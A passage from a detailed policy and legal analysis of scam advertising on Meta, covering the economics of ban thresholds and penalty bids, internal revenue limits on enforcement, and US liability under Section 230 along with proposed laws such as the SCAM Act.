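Meta would lose only part of this revenue by removing the ads. In the earlier auction to reach a 70-year-old woman, the platform earned $20 per thousand views, and only $5 of that depended on the scammer. If the same proportion held for the whole $7 billion, removing every high-risk scam ad would cost Meta about $1.75 billion a year. The real proportion could be much higher or lower, depending on how many honest advertisers want to reach the same users.

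### Banning only at 95% certainty

Meta bans an advertiser only if its software puts the probability of fraud at 95% or more. A simple comparison of costs shows how cautious that is. Let p be the probability of fraud, B the cost of banning an honest advertiser, and H the cost of leaving a scammer on the platform. Banning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, and not banning has an expected cost of p × H. Banning is the better choice when

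p > B / (B + H)

For this threshold to be 95%, B must be 19 times H, which means that banning one honest advertiser counts as much as letting 19 scammers continue.

Suppose instead that a wrongful ban costs a hearing-aid shop $5,000 in sales, while a scammer takes $20,000 from victims before anyone else intervenes. The right threshold would be 5,000 / 25,000, or 20%.

The ratio of 19 depends on the assumptions that all wrongful bans are equally costly, all scammers are equally harmful, and the software's probabilities are accurate. If only 80% of the advertisers scored at 95% were really scammers, the ratio would be 4. The ratio also assumes that Meta must either ban an advertiser or do nothing, but Meta can also charge suspects more. If the higher charges halved the harm and cost honest advertisers nothing, the ratio would be 9.5. Meta may have chosen 95% without any such calculation.

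Victims bear most of the harm from a scammer, while the platform loses revenue whether it bans a scammer or an honest shop. A platform that considers only its own money would therefore ban scammers only if keeping them led to fines or drove away other business.

In a February 2026 letter, members of the US House of Representatives complained to Meta that its enforcement thresholds had let criminal networks profit (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). Consumer groups asked Meta that month to suspend, quarantine or investigate advertisers with a moderate risk of fraud (National Consumers League, 2026). A temporary suspension does less damage to an honest business than a ban, so it requires less certainty that the advertiser is a scammer. If a suspension did a tenth as much damage and stopped scammers equally well, the same reasoning that gives a 95% certainty threshold for a ban would give about 66%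 for a suspension.

Meta was even more lenient with its biggest advertisers. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" received more than 500 strikes and stayed open. Size alone doesn't justify a higher threshold, because although wrongly banning a big advertiser costs more, a big scammer also reaches more victims.

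### Charging suspects more

Suspects below the 95% threshold may face a penalty bid, a handicap in the ad auction that Meta introduced in 2024.

Suppose the scammer with the fake benefits card wants three advertising spaces, each with 1,000 views, and scores $30 in each auction. The best honest rival scores $12 for the first space, $20 for the second and $27 for the third. The next honest bidder always scores $10. The winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, as in the earlier example. The table shows who wins and what they pay if the platform does nothing, cuts the scammer's score by 20% or 50%, or bans the scammer:

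| | No penalty | Score cut by 20% | Score cut by 50% | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space 1 | Scammer, $12 | Scammer, $15 | Scammer, $24 | Honest rival, $10 |
| Space 2 | Scammer, $20 | Scammer, $25 | Honest rival, $15 | Honest rival, $10 |
| Space 3 | Scammer, $27 | Honest rival, $24 | Honest rival, $15 | Honest rival, $10 |
| Views of scam ads | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Platform's income | $59 | $64 | $54 | $30 |

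With the 20% cut, the scammer's score falls to $24. That is too low to win the third space, and the scammer pays 25% more for the other two. The platform shows a third fewer scam ads and earns more than before. With the 50% cut, it shows two-thirds fewer and earns slightly less.

Both penalties earn the platform far more than a ban, partly because the scammer's losing bids still raise the price for honest advertisers. In the third ad space, the honest advertiser pays $24 when the scammer has a small handicap and $10 when the scammer is banned.

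Stone said that tests of penalty bids had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's total ad revenue. The larger cut had a similar result. KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* reports one lawsuit's claim that "the riskier the advertiser, the more money Meta makes". This is true of each ad that a penalised scammer still buys, but not necessarily of Meta's total income.

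Penalty bids also affect some scammers much more than others. In the second space, the 20% cut raises the price from 67 cents to 83 cents a click. The scammer in the earlier example, who takes $900 from one in every thousand people who click, can afford only 70 cents and would have to stop. One who takes $18,000 could afford $17.80, so the increase would make little difference. The penalty therefore tends to leave in place the scams that take the most from each victim, such as fake investments.

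Meta did not always ban an advertiser, even when it had strong evidence of deception. In 2024 it found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta began charging the company more, and says it later cut ties. When Reuters looked for the company's headquarters, it found that the address didn't exist.

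### A limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager responsible wrote. The limit included revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake.

At $7 billion a year, high-risk scam ads would bring in $3.5 billion in six months. The team could have blocked at most about 4% of that spending, assuming it made no mistakes and no honest advertisers took the empty spaces. Four scam campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had together earned it $67 million a month. Losing that revenue would have used up the team's entire allowance for lost revenue in about two months.

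Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's own targets partly support his account. The company planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods by 2.8 percentage points by the end of 2025, nearly 19 times that figure. It could hardly have done so under a strict, company-wide limit unless honest advertisers replaced most of the lost revenue or other teams made most of the cuts. But a projection can still make staff cautious if a manager tells them to stay within it.

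### Fines and compensation

Meta's staff were certain that the company would be fined for scam ads and expected fines of up to $1 billion. In an internal document from November 2024, they compared this with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. They concluded that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only when regulators were about to act. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denies that this is the company's policy.

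Meta earns about $1.28 per thousand views of high-risk scam ads. A $1 billion fine, spread over a year of those ads, would be about 18 cents per thousand views. Even if Meta would lose only a quarter of the $1.28 by removing the ads, it gains 32 cents by running them, which is more than the fine. A fixed fine also does little to deter the company from running one more ad, since it would expect to pay about the same either way.

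Having to compensate victims could make a scam ad unprofitable for a platform. In economic models of liability, a company prevents harm when doing so costs less than the compensation it would otherwise expect to pay. In the auction for the woman of 70, the fake card gets 30 clicks per thousand views. If one person in a thousand who click loses $900, the ad causes an average of $27 in losses per thousand views, while the platform gains $5. The platform would do better to refuse the ad if it had to repay more than about 19% of the losses.

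Making the platform repay everything would also carry a danger. By the same calculation, it would refuse any similar ad with more than a 19% chance of being a scam. Among ads just above that level, it would turn away about four honest advertisers for every scammer. It would ignore the honest advertisers' lost sales, just as it now has little reason to count victims' losses.

Meta's staff calculated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion, according to the Reuters article in Carrier Management. That is more than Meta's estimated worldwide revenue from high-risk scam ads. In 2025 the company gave scams the highest possible score in its internal ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. Meta acted quickly when Taiwan threatened fines larger than its profit there.

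The legal risk has grown since those estimates. Meta told investors in its first-quarter 2026 report that it had received further requests from authorities after the news coverage of late 2025. Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, seeking its profits from scam ads as well as penalties (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). If courts regularly took those profits, a platform could no longer treat fines as a small cost of earning them.

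### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad. These advertisers brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this, over $3 billion, came from ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. It believed that about a quarter of all such ads on its platforms worldwide came from China.

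Meta created a team to deal with banned ads from Chinese advertisers. In the second half of 2024, the share of Meta's revenue from China that came from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%, a difference worth about $1.8 billion a year at 2024 sales.

In late 2024, after what one document calls an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause its work and then disbanded it. Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, the share of banned ads had risen to about 16%.

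The fall shows that Meta could greatly reduce these ads within months, using methods it already had. The rise is harder to attribute only to Meta's decision to close the team, because Meta also chose to let agencies back in at about the same time. It reinstated 4,000 smaller ones, according to *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025).

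Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Moving staff to work on more harmful scams elsewhere could in principle protect more users, even if Chinese ads got worse. But in February 2025 Meta's managers decided not to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from other countries, and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China.

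Revenue also influenced decisions about individual accounts. After the May 2025 check traced most of a sample of banned ads to protected accounts, an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing only the worst accounts, which accounted for about a tenth of the spending on banned ads, though they expected the advertisers to return through other accounts. They first wanted to check that the ad growth teams would not object.

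Meta pays Chinese agencies a commission of roughly 10%, so the agencies also profit when scammers buy ads. In early 2025 Meta began paying less to agencies that brought in too many bad ads. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, told Lazarus that the company could go further and "just fire your worst-performing customers".

### Making scam ads harder to find

A platform can also reduce the risk of regulation by making scam ads less visible to regulators. Meta tried to do this in Japan by deleting scam ads from Ad Library searches. It feared that Japan would require it to verify all advertisers, and its staff knew that officials were using the library as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams.

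Staff wrote that they wanted scam ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, their searches found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent member of Japan's ruling party said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan did not impose the rule, though it may have had other reasons.

Meta then compiled lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might use. It also made searches show only active ads by default, which hid scams it had already blocked, and had its software check ads again whenever they appeared in a search. Managers considered removing keyword search but feared how regulators would react. Meta says it isn't considering that now.

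Meta also removes these ads from its platforms, so the searches protect some users. But the searches can make the improvement look much larger than it is. Staff called what they were managing "prevalence perception". If a country has 1,000 scam ads and only 100 contain the words that officials search for, deleting those 100 reduces the total by 10%, but the officials then find none.

### Reasons to remove the ads

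Scam ads can also cost a platform money. In a Polish interview with Money.pl in October 2026, Meta's Nathaniel Gleicher argued that fighting scams makes business sense for the company and denied that it had limited spending on the problem (*Meta tłumaczy się ze scamu*, 2026).

The main commercial argument against running scam ads is that they erode users' trust. Meta warns investors that people may use its products less if they don't find them trustworthy. But *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an internal memo described users who distrusted the company but kept logging in. Meta's quarterly ad revenue had risen 27% to $59.36 billion. It might have grown faster without scams, but there is little sign that they have driven many users away. Someone whose friends and family are all on Facebook can't easily leave, even after losing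 money.

Honest advertisers may have more influence. Leathern says that when people stop trusting ads, they work less well for every advertiser. In a UK survey by the research group Credos, 17% of people said an ad had scammed them in 2025, and scam ads were the fastest-growing reason for distrust. Yet overall trust in advertising reached a five-year high that year. Honest companies also lose sales when scammers outbid them. Santa Clara County in California argues in its own lawsuit that scam ads squeeze out legitimate small businesses, according to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026). In the auction example, though, a platform earns more when scammers compete with honest companies.

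These pressures can protect some people better than others. In 2022 Meta classified scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on scammers who imitated celebrities and big brands, because upsetting those groups threatened user engagement and revenue. An 80-year-old who has lost her savings to an unknown "adviser" has much less influence over Meta than a famous actor or a large advertiser.

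Meta has also set targets. After executives presented a plan to Zuckerberg in October 2024, they aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, gambling and banned goods every year until 2027. The plan was deliberately moderate and gave priority to countries where Meta expected regulators to act soon. The table applies the targets to the company's revenue. The 2025 total comes from Meta (2026), and the later ones assume that revenue keeps growing by 22% a year, as it did in 2025:

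| Year | Share from scams and banned goods | Total revenue | Revenue from scams and banned goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.1% (estimate) | $164.5bn | $16.6bn |
| 2025 | 7.3% (target) | $201.0bn | $14.7bn |
| 2026 | 6.0% (target) | $245bn | $14.7bn |
| 2027 | 5.8% (target) | $299bn | $17.3bn |

Meta could meet every target and still earn more from these ads in 2027 than in 2024. Users wouldn't necessarily see more of them, because part of the growth in revenue comes from higher ad prices. Meeting the targets would still be a large improvement, since these ads would bring in about $30 billion in 2027 if their share of revenue stayed at 10.1%. Amin said in February 2026 that Meta expected the share from scams to have fallen in 2025, but gave no figure.

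Some anti-scam work costs a platform little advertising revenue. In October 2026, Meta and 14 other technology companies helped police from ten countries disrupt scam networks in West Africa, according to Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026). Closing a fake profile that sends romantic messages costs Meta no ad sales, so Meta has less financial reason to tolerate scams that don't use ads than scams that do.

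### Google and TikTok

The auction calculations would apply to any platform that auctions ads. An extra bidder raises the price whether or not the bidder is honest, and the platform usually doesn't bear the victim's loss. Google and TikTok therefore have some of the same reasons to tolerate scam ads.

Platforms don't all appear to have made the same choices. Meta's consultants at Propellerfish found that TikTok was stricter than Meta in China and reported that Google required thorough identity checks there. Meta's incentives therefore help explain its decisions but did not make them inevitable.

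Google may have more to lose from a bad ad, since someone who searches for a Medicare plan and finds a fraud can easily blame the search engine and switch to another. But commercial interests also limit Google's rules. In 2025 it joined Meta in signing a voluntary anti-scam charter in Hong Kong. According to a Meta lobbyist, regulators then relaxed rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. Google says it decided independently to sign because the charter would help its customers.

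Official figures also suggest that Meta has a larger scam problem than its rivals. The British regulator that linked Meta to 54% of payment scam losses in 2023 found that this was more than double the share of all other social platforms combined. In Singapore, police said in February 2024 that over 90% of people defrauded through social media had met the scammer on Facebook or Instagram. Both figures include scams that didn't use paid ads, and Meta's platforms have very many users, so neither figure measures how strictly each company reviews its ads.

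The Reuters documents come only from Meta. Google and TikTok may have similar estimates of scam revenue, thresholds for bans or limits on lost sales, and any of these could be better or worse than Meta's. Most of the evidence that rivals are stricter comes from Meta's own research, and Meta had no obvious reason to bias it in their favour.

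## When is a platform liable under US law?

A US platform is usually not liable for a scam ad that someone else wrote, even if the platform was paid to run the ad and its software selected the victim to see it. Courts have accepted that a platform may still be liable if it breaks a promise to act against scams or if its own AI tools add false claims to an ad. No court has yet held Meta liable for a victim's losses on either ground. A bill in Congress would give victims a clearer right to sue, but it is still in committee.

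### What Section 230 protects

Under Section 230, courts can't treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of content that someone else provided, according to the *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the law firm Katten's publication on advertising. Without this rule, Ruth, the widow in the invented case, might argue that Facebook shared responsibility for her loss because it published the ad for the benefits card, as a newspaper publishes the ads it prints.

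The protection doesn't apply if the service is itself "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. In a 2008 case about the website Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a service crosses this line when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, gives the example of changing "Joe is not a thief" to "Joe is a thief". Correcting Joe's spelling would not count. (Eric Goldman is a law professor at Santa Clara University who generally favours broad protection for online services.)

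Section 230 does not restrict federal criminal prosecutions, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. But it can block civil claims under state law, including those a state or county brings. Fraud, negligence and breach of contract are mainly matters of state law, so Section 230 affects most claims a scam victim might make.

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to prove the case. Most of the rulings below came when Meta asked a judge to dismiss a suit at the start. At that stage the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. So a ruling against Meta doesn't establish that it did what the plaintiffs say.

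In August 2026, in a case about social media addiction, the Ninth Circuit described Section 230 as a defence to liability, not an immunity from lawsuits, and refused to hear Meta's appeal at that stage, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. If a judge rejects the defence in a scam case, Meta may similarly have to hand over internal records, and perhaps go to trial, before it can appeal.

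### Neutral tools and broken promises

In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), a federal court in California applied Section 230 to fraudulent ads for mobile phone services. The plaintiff complained that Google's keyword tool had steered advertisers towards the phrase "free ringtone", but the judge considered the tool neutral. Goldman told American Banker that courts have widely applied Section 230 to fraudulent ads since then.

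The Ninth Circuit made an exception to Section 230 for contracts in *Calise v. Meta* (June 2024). The plaintiffs had lost money to scam ads on Facebook. They alleged that Meta courted Chinese advertisers although about 30% of them broke its rules, and that it told employees to ignore violations. The court examined the legal duty behind each claim. Section 230 applies if the duty would force the platform to monitor other people's content, but not if the duty comes from something other than publishing, such as an agreement.

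On this reasoning, the court let the plaintiffs continue with their claim that Meta had broken a promise to take "appropriate action" against scams. It blocked their claims for negligence, unfair competition and the return of Meta's profits, because Meta could avoid liability for these only by vetting the ads. It suggested that a claim for failing to warn users might fare better.

The plaintiffs also argued that Meta had lost its Section 230 protection by soliciting and helping the scammers. The court disagreed because Meta offered the same help to honest advertisers, who were the majority even in China by the plaintiffs' own figures. Goldman reads the decision to mean that Section 230 would protect Meta even if it had deliberately adjusted its algorithm to earn more from scam ads.

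Goldman considers the ruling incoherent. Taking "appropriate action" against a scam ad means not publishing it, so the contract claim would require Meta to do the same thing as the claims the court blocked. Plaintiffs can nearly always find a sentence in a platform's terms that sounds like a promise. In the same week, a California state appeals court applied Section 230 to a contract claim against YouTube over videos of animal abuse. But the exception has some logic, because a platform can avoid a contractual duty by not making the promise, whereas it can't opt out of negligence law.

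The exception may have little practical effect, because the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Meta had promised anything. Goldman predicted that the contract claim would fail once a court read Meta's terms closely. In 2026 a judge in another case found that similar terms required users not to post scams, but that Meta's own statements about fighting fraud were only "aspirational".

Facebook users who say they lost money to fake ads now have an appeal on the same subject before the Ninth Circuit. They argue that Meta can keep scammers off the platform, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). In its September 2026 brief, Meta said that the phrase "appropriate action" in its terms warns users that it might remove their posts. Meta argued that the terms do not promise "the impossible task of preventing a user from ever being exposed" to misleading content, according to MediaPost's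 *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). That may be true, but a promise to make a reasonable effort would not require Meta to prevent all exposure.

Section 230 can also bar a contract claim. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken their agreement by cancelling the site's Facebook account. The court said Meta had acted as a publisher, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*.

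### When Meta's software writes the ad

*Forrest v. Meta* tests whether a platform can lose its protection by helping to make an ad. Scammers used the likeness of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, to promote fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes. According to Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms*, Forrest alleges that Meta has known about the scams since 2019 and that its tools, some of which use AI, contributed to the ads. Meta replied that only the scammers created them. In 2024, Judge Casey Pitts found that this was a factual dispute and refused to dismiss the case. It is now in discovery, when each side must share its evidence with the other.

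*Bouck v. Meta* involved more direct help from AI. The ads impersonated Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, and promoted a stock-trading group, claiming 95% accuracy and daily returns of 30% to 40%. People who responded joined WhatsApp chats, where the scammers coached them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The scammers allegedly sold their own shares as these purchases pushed the price up. Investors say they lost more than $300 million. In March 2025, federal prosecutors charged seven people in China over the scheme.

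The investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which can generate text and pictures for an ad. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that Section 230 would not protect Meta if it had been "literally generating, using artificial intelligence, the images and text in the advertisements". He accepted that the tool would not have produced the false claims without the scammers' instructions, but said the language was "still the creation of Meta".

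According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, Seeborg illustrated this with a user who asks for an ad promising astronomical returns and gets lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The tool produced the same line when Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested it. His test shows that the tool can add such language, but not that it wrote any of the ads the investors saw.

Seeborg decided *Suddeth v. Meta* on the same day. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose faces scammers had used in similar ads for Chinese penny stocks. One of the stocks lost 90% of its value in minutes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*. The plaintiffs argued that Meta's algorithms had helped to develop the fraud by finding the people most likely to respond. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers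 alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' faces and invent their endorsements, and the delivery tools were "content neutral on their own".

Under the wording of Section 230, a platform's protection depends on who created the content, so writing a false claim is treated differently from choosing who sees it. If a scammer uploads a finished deepfake and Meta's software shows it to a million people over 65, Section 230 probably protects Meta. Meta may lose that protection if its software adds a false sentence to the scammer's ad, even if only a hundred people see it. This test doesn't separate the most harmful conduct from the least.

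Much of what ad software does falls between writing an ad and delivering it. It may choose the most effective of five photographs, for example, or move a slogan to the top. In *Forrest*, the court accepted that optimising an ad's appearance to attract more responses could be enough for a platform to lose Section 230 protection (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). Another judge might easily see such optimisation as a neutral tool, since it works the same way for a legitimate advertiser such as a hearing-aid shop.

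The outcome can also depend on what a victim can find out. Horwitz knew which words came from Meta because he was the advertiser. Ruth would see only the finished ad, and she can't demand Meta's records unless her case survives the first motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* may have lost partly because they did not allege that AI had written the ads, rather than because Meta had treated their scammers differently.

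Goldman regards *Forrest* and *Bouck* as outliers. He told American Banker that the Ninth Circuit keeps rejecting attempts to get around Section 230 by pointing to algorithms. However, this objection applies better to *Suddeth* than to *Bouck*. His *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* accepts that *Bouck* could mean Section 230 covers little of what generative AI writes, unless the AI only repeats what someone gave it. Both decisions come from trial judges, so other courts don't have to follow them.

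### Can software "know" that an ad is a scam?

The investors in *Bouck* also claimed that Meta had aided and abetted the fraud, which normally requires knowing about it. Seeborg thought that "even a cursory look" at the ad would arouse suspicion. Meta replied that only software had reviewed the ad. He called this argument "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software and could not then claim ignorance.

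Goldman calls this treatment superficial. Because software now scans an enormous amount of material without human involvement, he thinks courts need to consider carefully when a company "knows" what its software has processed. If courts counted only what humans knew, a platform could avoid liability by dismissing its reviewers. But if they treated scanning an ad as knowing everything about it, a platform would count as knowing about every scam its software had scanned and failed to recognise.

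A plaintiff may be able to avoid this problem by showing how the software rated the advertiser. Meta's internal documents describe scoring advertisers on the probability of fraud and charging some suspected ones more. If Meta's system had rated an advertiser as probably fraudulent and then charged it more, a court wouldn't need to decide what someone glancing at the ad would have noticed, but it would still have to decide whether suspecting a fraud is the same as knowing about it. The law firm Finnegan expected Meta's knowledge to be a central issue in *Bouck*, but the case ended before the court could examine it.

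### Why the investors lost anyway

On 11 June 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998. The Act bars state-law class actions that allege false statements in connection with buying or selling nationally traded securities. Congress passed it to stop investors from using state law to avoid the stricter requirements of federal securities suits.

To get past Section 230, the investors had said that Meta made some of the false statements. But the 1998 Act prohibits group suits over false statements that led people to buy shares. The investors replied that Meta's statements had drawn them into the chat groups and were not material to their decision to buy. Seeborg said they were trying "to have it both ways", because the Act barred the suit if the statements were material and the claims failed on their merits if they were not.

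Goldman had seen this pattern before, where plaintiffs overcome Section 230 with an argument that then defeats the rest of their case. The investors could in theory sue under federal securities law, but he doubts they will, because those claims are hard to plead and even harder to bring against a platform.

A different judge dismissed two similar suits on 17 July for the same reason. The investors in those suits had lost nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

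*Suddeth* has continued because Seeborg let the plaintiffs revise their complaint. In May, Meta asked him to dismiss the revised complaint permanently, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that he called Meta's arguments "very compelling" at a hearing in August.

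The 1998 Act would not affect many of the scams that older people encounter. A fake Medicare card is not a security, and a fake trading website usually doesn't sell real shares on a national exchange. The Act also doesn't stop one victim from suing alone, so it would not have blocked a suit by Ruth. Section 230 probably would have, because the marketer made the false video before uploading it, while Meta sold the ad space and found the audience.

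### Suits by governments and consumer groups

Governments and consumer groups began suing Meta soon after Reuters published internal Meta documents. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, accusing the company of knowingly profiting from scam ads. Three more suits followed in 2026.

The Consumer Federation of America filed a class action in April on behalf of itself and Facebook users in Washington, DC. According to Winters's testimony to a Senate committee, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), the suit alleges that Meta knowingly allowed scam ads, maximised its profits from them and misled people about its safeguards. Meta has invoked Section 230. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the Federation told the judge in July that the law does not give Meta "sweeping immunity".

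Santa Clara County sued Meta on 11 May on behalf of the people of California. Its outside lawyers, BLB&G, summarise the claims in *People of the State of California v. Meta*. The county accuses Meta of breaking California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising, and of breaching its contracts with users and advertisers. It also alleges that Meta's AI tools contribute materially to the fraud, the argument that succeeded against Section 230 in *Bouck*. The county wants restitution, an order changing Meta's conduct, and civil penalties, with higher penalties for harm to older people.

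A Meta spokesperson said Santa Clara County's suit relies on a Reuters report that "distorts our motives" (Wagner, 2026, *Santa Clara County is suing Meta over allegations it profited*). Meta says it will fight the case.

On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams, Stanciuc reports. The attorney general, Peter Neronha, alleges that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law by exposing users to fraud while claiming to keep them safe. Examples in the complaint include an ad, run in over 2,000 versions, for a supposed way to reverse Alzheimer's within 45 days, and the impersonation of the Bank of America executive. Neronha is seeking penalties, refunds, Meta's profits and a court-appointed monitor to oversee the company's work on scam ads.

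These suits partly avoid Section 230 by accusing Meta of making false statements about itself. If Meta told users it was doing all it could while holding back enforcement to protect revenue, the misleading words would be its own and not a scammer's. The Ninth Circuit has allowed a similar claim about Apple's marketing, though Goldman notes that the decision is not binding precedent. The plaintiffs must still show that Meta said something specific enough to mislead people. "We aggressively fight scams" may be too vague to prove false, especially since Meta removed 159 million scam ads in a year.

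Santa Clara County's contract claim may be harder to win than the one in *Calise*, because the county sued in a California state court. The Ninth Circuit's exception does not bind that court, which may instead follow the state appeals court's ruling for YouTube.

The complaints repeat the internal estimates of $7 billion in revenue and 15 billion scam ads a day, but no court has tested those figures. One plaintiffs' firm, BLB&G, wrongly describes the $7 billion as more than 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, apparently confusing it with the wider estimate for all banned ads.

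### The SCAM Act and the SAFE Platforms Act

Legislators could settle many of these disputes by imposing a duty directly on platforms. The main federal proposal is the *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act*, or SCAM Act. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, introduced it as S. 3774 on 4 February 2026. The House version is H.R. 7548, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex.

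The SAFE Platforms Act is a model law for states. New York's version, the New York State Senate's *SAFE platforms act* (2026), is a bill from March 2026. The two proposals differ most in who could sue and in how they treat Section 230:

| | SCAM Act (federal) | SAFE Platforms Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Paid ads likely to cause consumers financial harm | Fraudulent content, paid or unpaid |
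| Advertiser must give | Legal name, location, contact details, and government ID or company documents | Legal name, address, email, phone, tax or other government number, and any company documents |
| After a user's report | Investigate within 72 hours and remove the ad within 24 hours of finding a violation | Acknowledge the report within three days |
| Who can enforce it | The FTC, state attorneys general and injured people | The state attorney general |
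| Possible cost to the platform | FTC penalties, and damages of up to three times the loss for knowing violations | Up to $5,000 per violation per day, plus restitution |
| Section 230 | Main protection would not apply | Main protection would still apply |

The SCAM Act would prohibit a platform from showing a fraudulent ad only if the platform took payment and failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. A platform would have to check identities, run a programme to detect impersonation, use both software and people to look for fraudulent ads, and give users a clear way to report them. It would also have to guard against false and stolen identities, which scammers already use to pass verification.

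A platform could protect itself by having the FTC approve its detection programme. Courts would then presume that the platform had taken reasonable steps, provided it enforced the programme and gave it adequate resources. If the company limited how much revenue its enforcement team could cost it, it might find those conditions harder to prove. The strength of this protection would depend largely on how demanding the FTC was and whether it could judge a system whose details only the platform understands.

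Under the bill, Ruth could sue without showing that Meta wrote any part of the ad. She would need to prove that Meta failed to take the required steps and that this failure injured her. If she won, she could recover her lawyers' fees and her $18,250, or up to $54,750 if Meta acted knowingly. She would have five years from discovering the violation to sue. Meta might argue that Daniel's five weeks of phone calls caused the loss, rather than the ad.

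The bill would keep another part of Section 230, which protects platforms when they remove material in good faith, so a platform that wrongly took down an honest shop's ad would still have that defence. State laws would remain in force, but a state could not start a suit against a company while the FTC was suing it over the same violations.

The definition of a platform leaves a large gap. It covers services that "predominantly" offer a forum for user content, which would include Facebook and presumably YouTube and TikTok, but it probably excludes Google's search engine, where scammers advertise imitations of official Medicare websites.

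The American Bankers Association and AARP support the bill, according to PYMNTS. Banks would benefit if platforms prevented more fraud or paid for more of it. The bill's findings cite an estimated $81.5 billion in losses to older adults in 2024 but omit that this is the top of an FTC range that starts at $10.1 billion, which makes the size of the problem look more certain than it is. The bill has gone no further than the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the tracking site Modern Action.

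New York's bill would prohibit platforms from contributing materially to fraudulent content, and from showing or promoting content that they know, or have reason to know, is fraudulent. It would also prohibit them from breaking some promises, for example by systematically disregarding their own commitments to prevent fraud. Users could see an advertiser's legal name, country and account age, which might help them question a supposed Medicare office with a week-old foreign account.

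The daily penalty could add up quickly if courts treated each copy of an ad as a separate violation. The account Senior Health Daily USA ran 59 identical versions of its ad for a fake Medicare card. Leaving them all up for a week could cost a platform about $2.1 million, compared with the $1.3 million the account spent on Meta in total. If courts counted the 59 versions as one violation, the maximum would be $35,000.

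However, New York's bill also disclaims any liability inconsistent with Section 230, which could weaken the bill considerably. A duty not to show content that a platform has reason to know is fraudulent looks very similar to the duties the Ninth Circuit blocked in *Calise*. New York's federal courts don't have to follow that decision, but Meta would surely cite it.

Consumer Reports' *Scams and Platforms* (2026) argues that new state duties can avoid Section 230 because a platform would be liable for its own failure to monitor, not for the scammer's conduct. But *Calise* held that Section 230 blocks a duty to monitor other people's content. A duty to check an advertiser's identity seems safer, since a platform can do this without looking at an ad. Unlike a state, Congress can avoid the conflict by amending Section 230, as the SCAM Act would.

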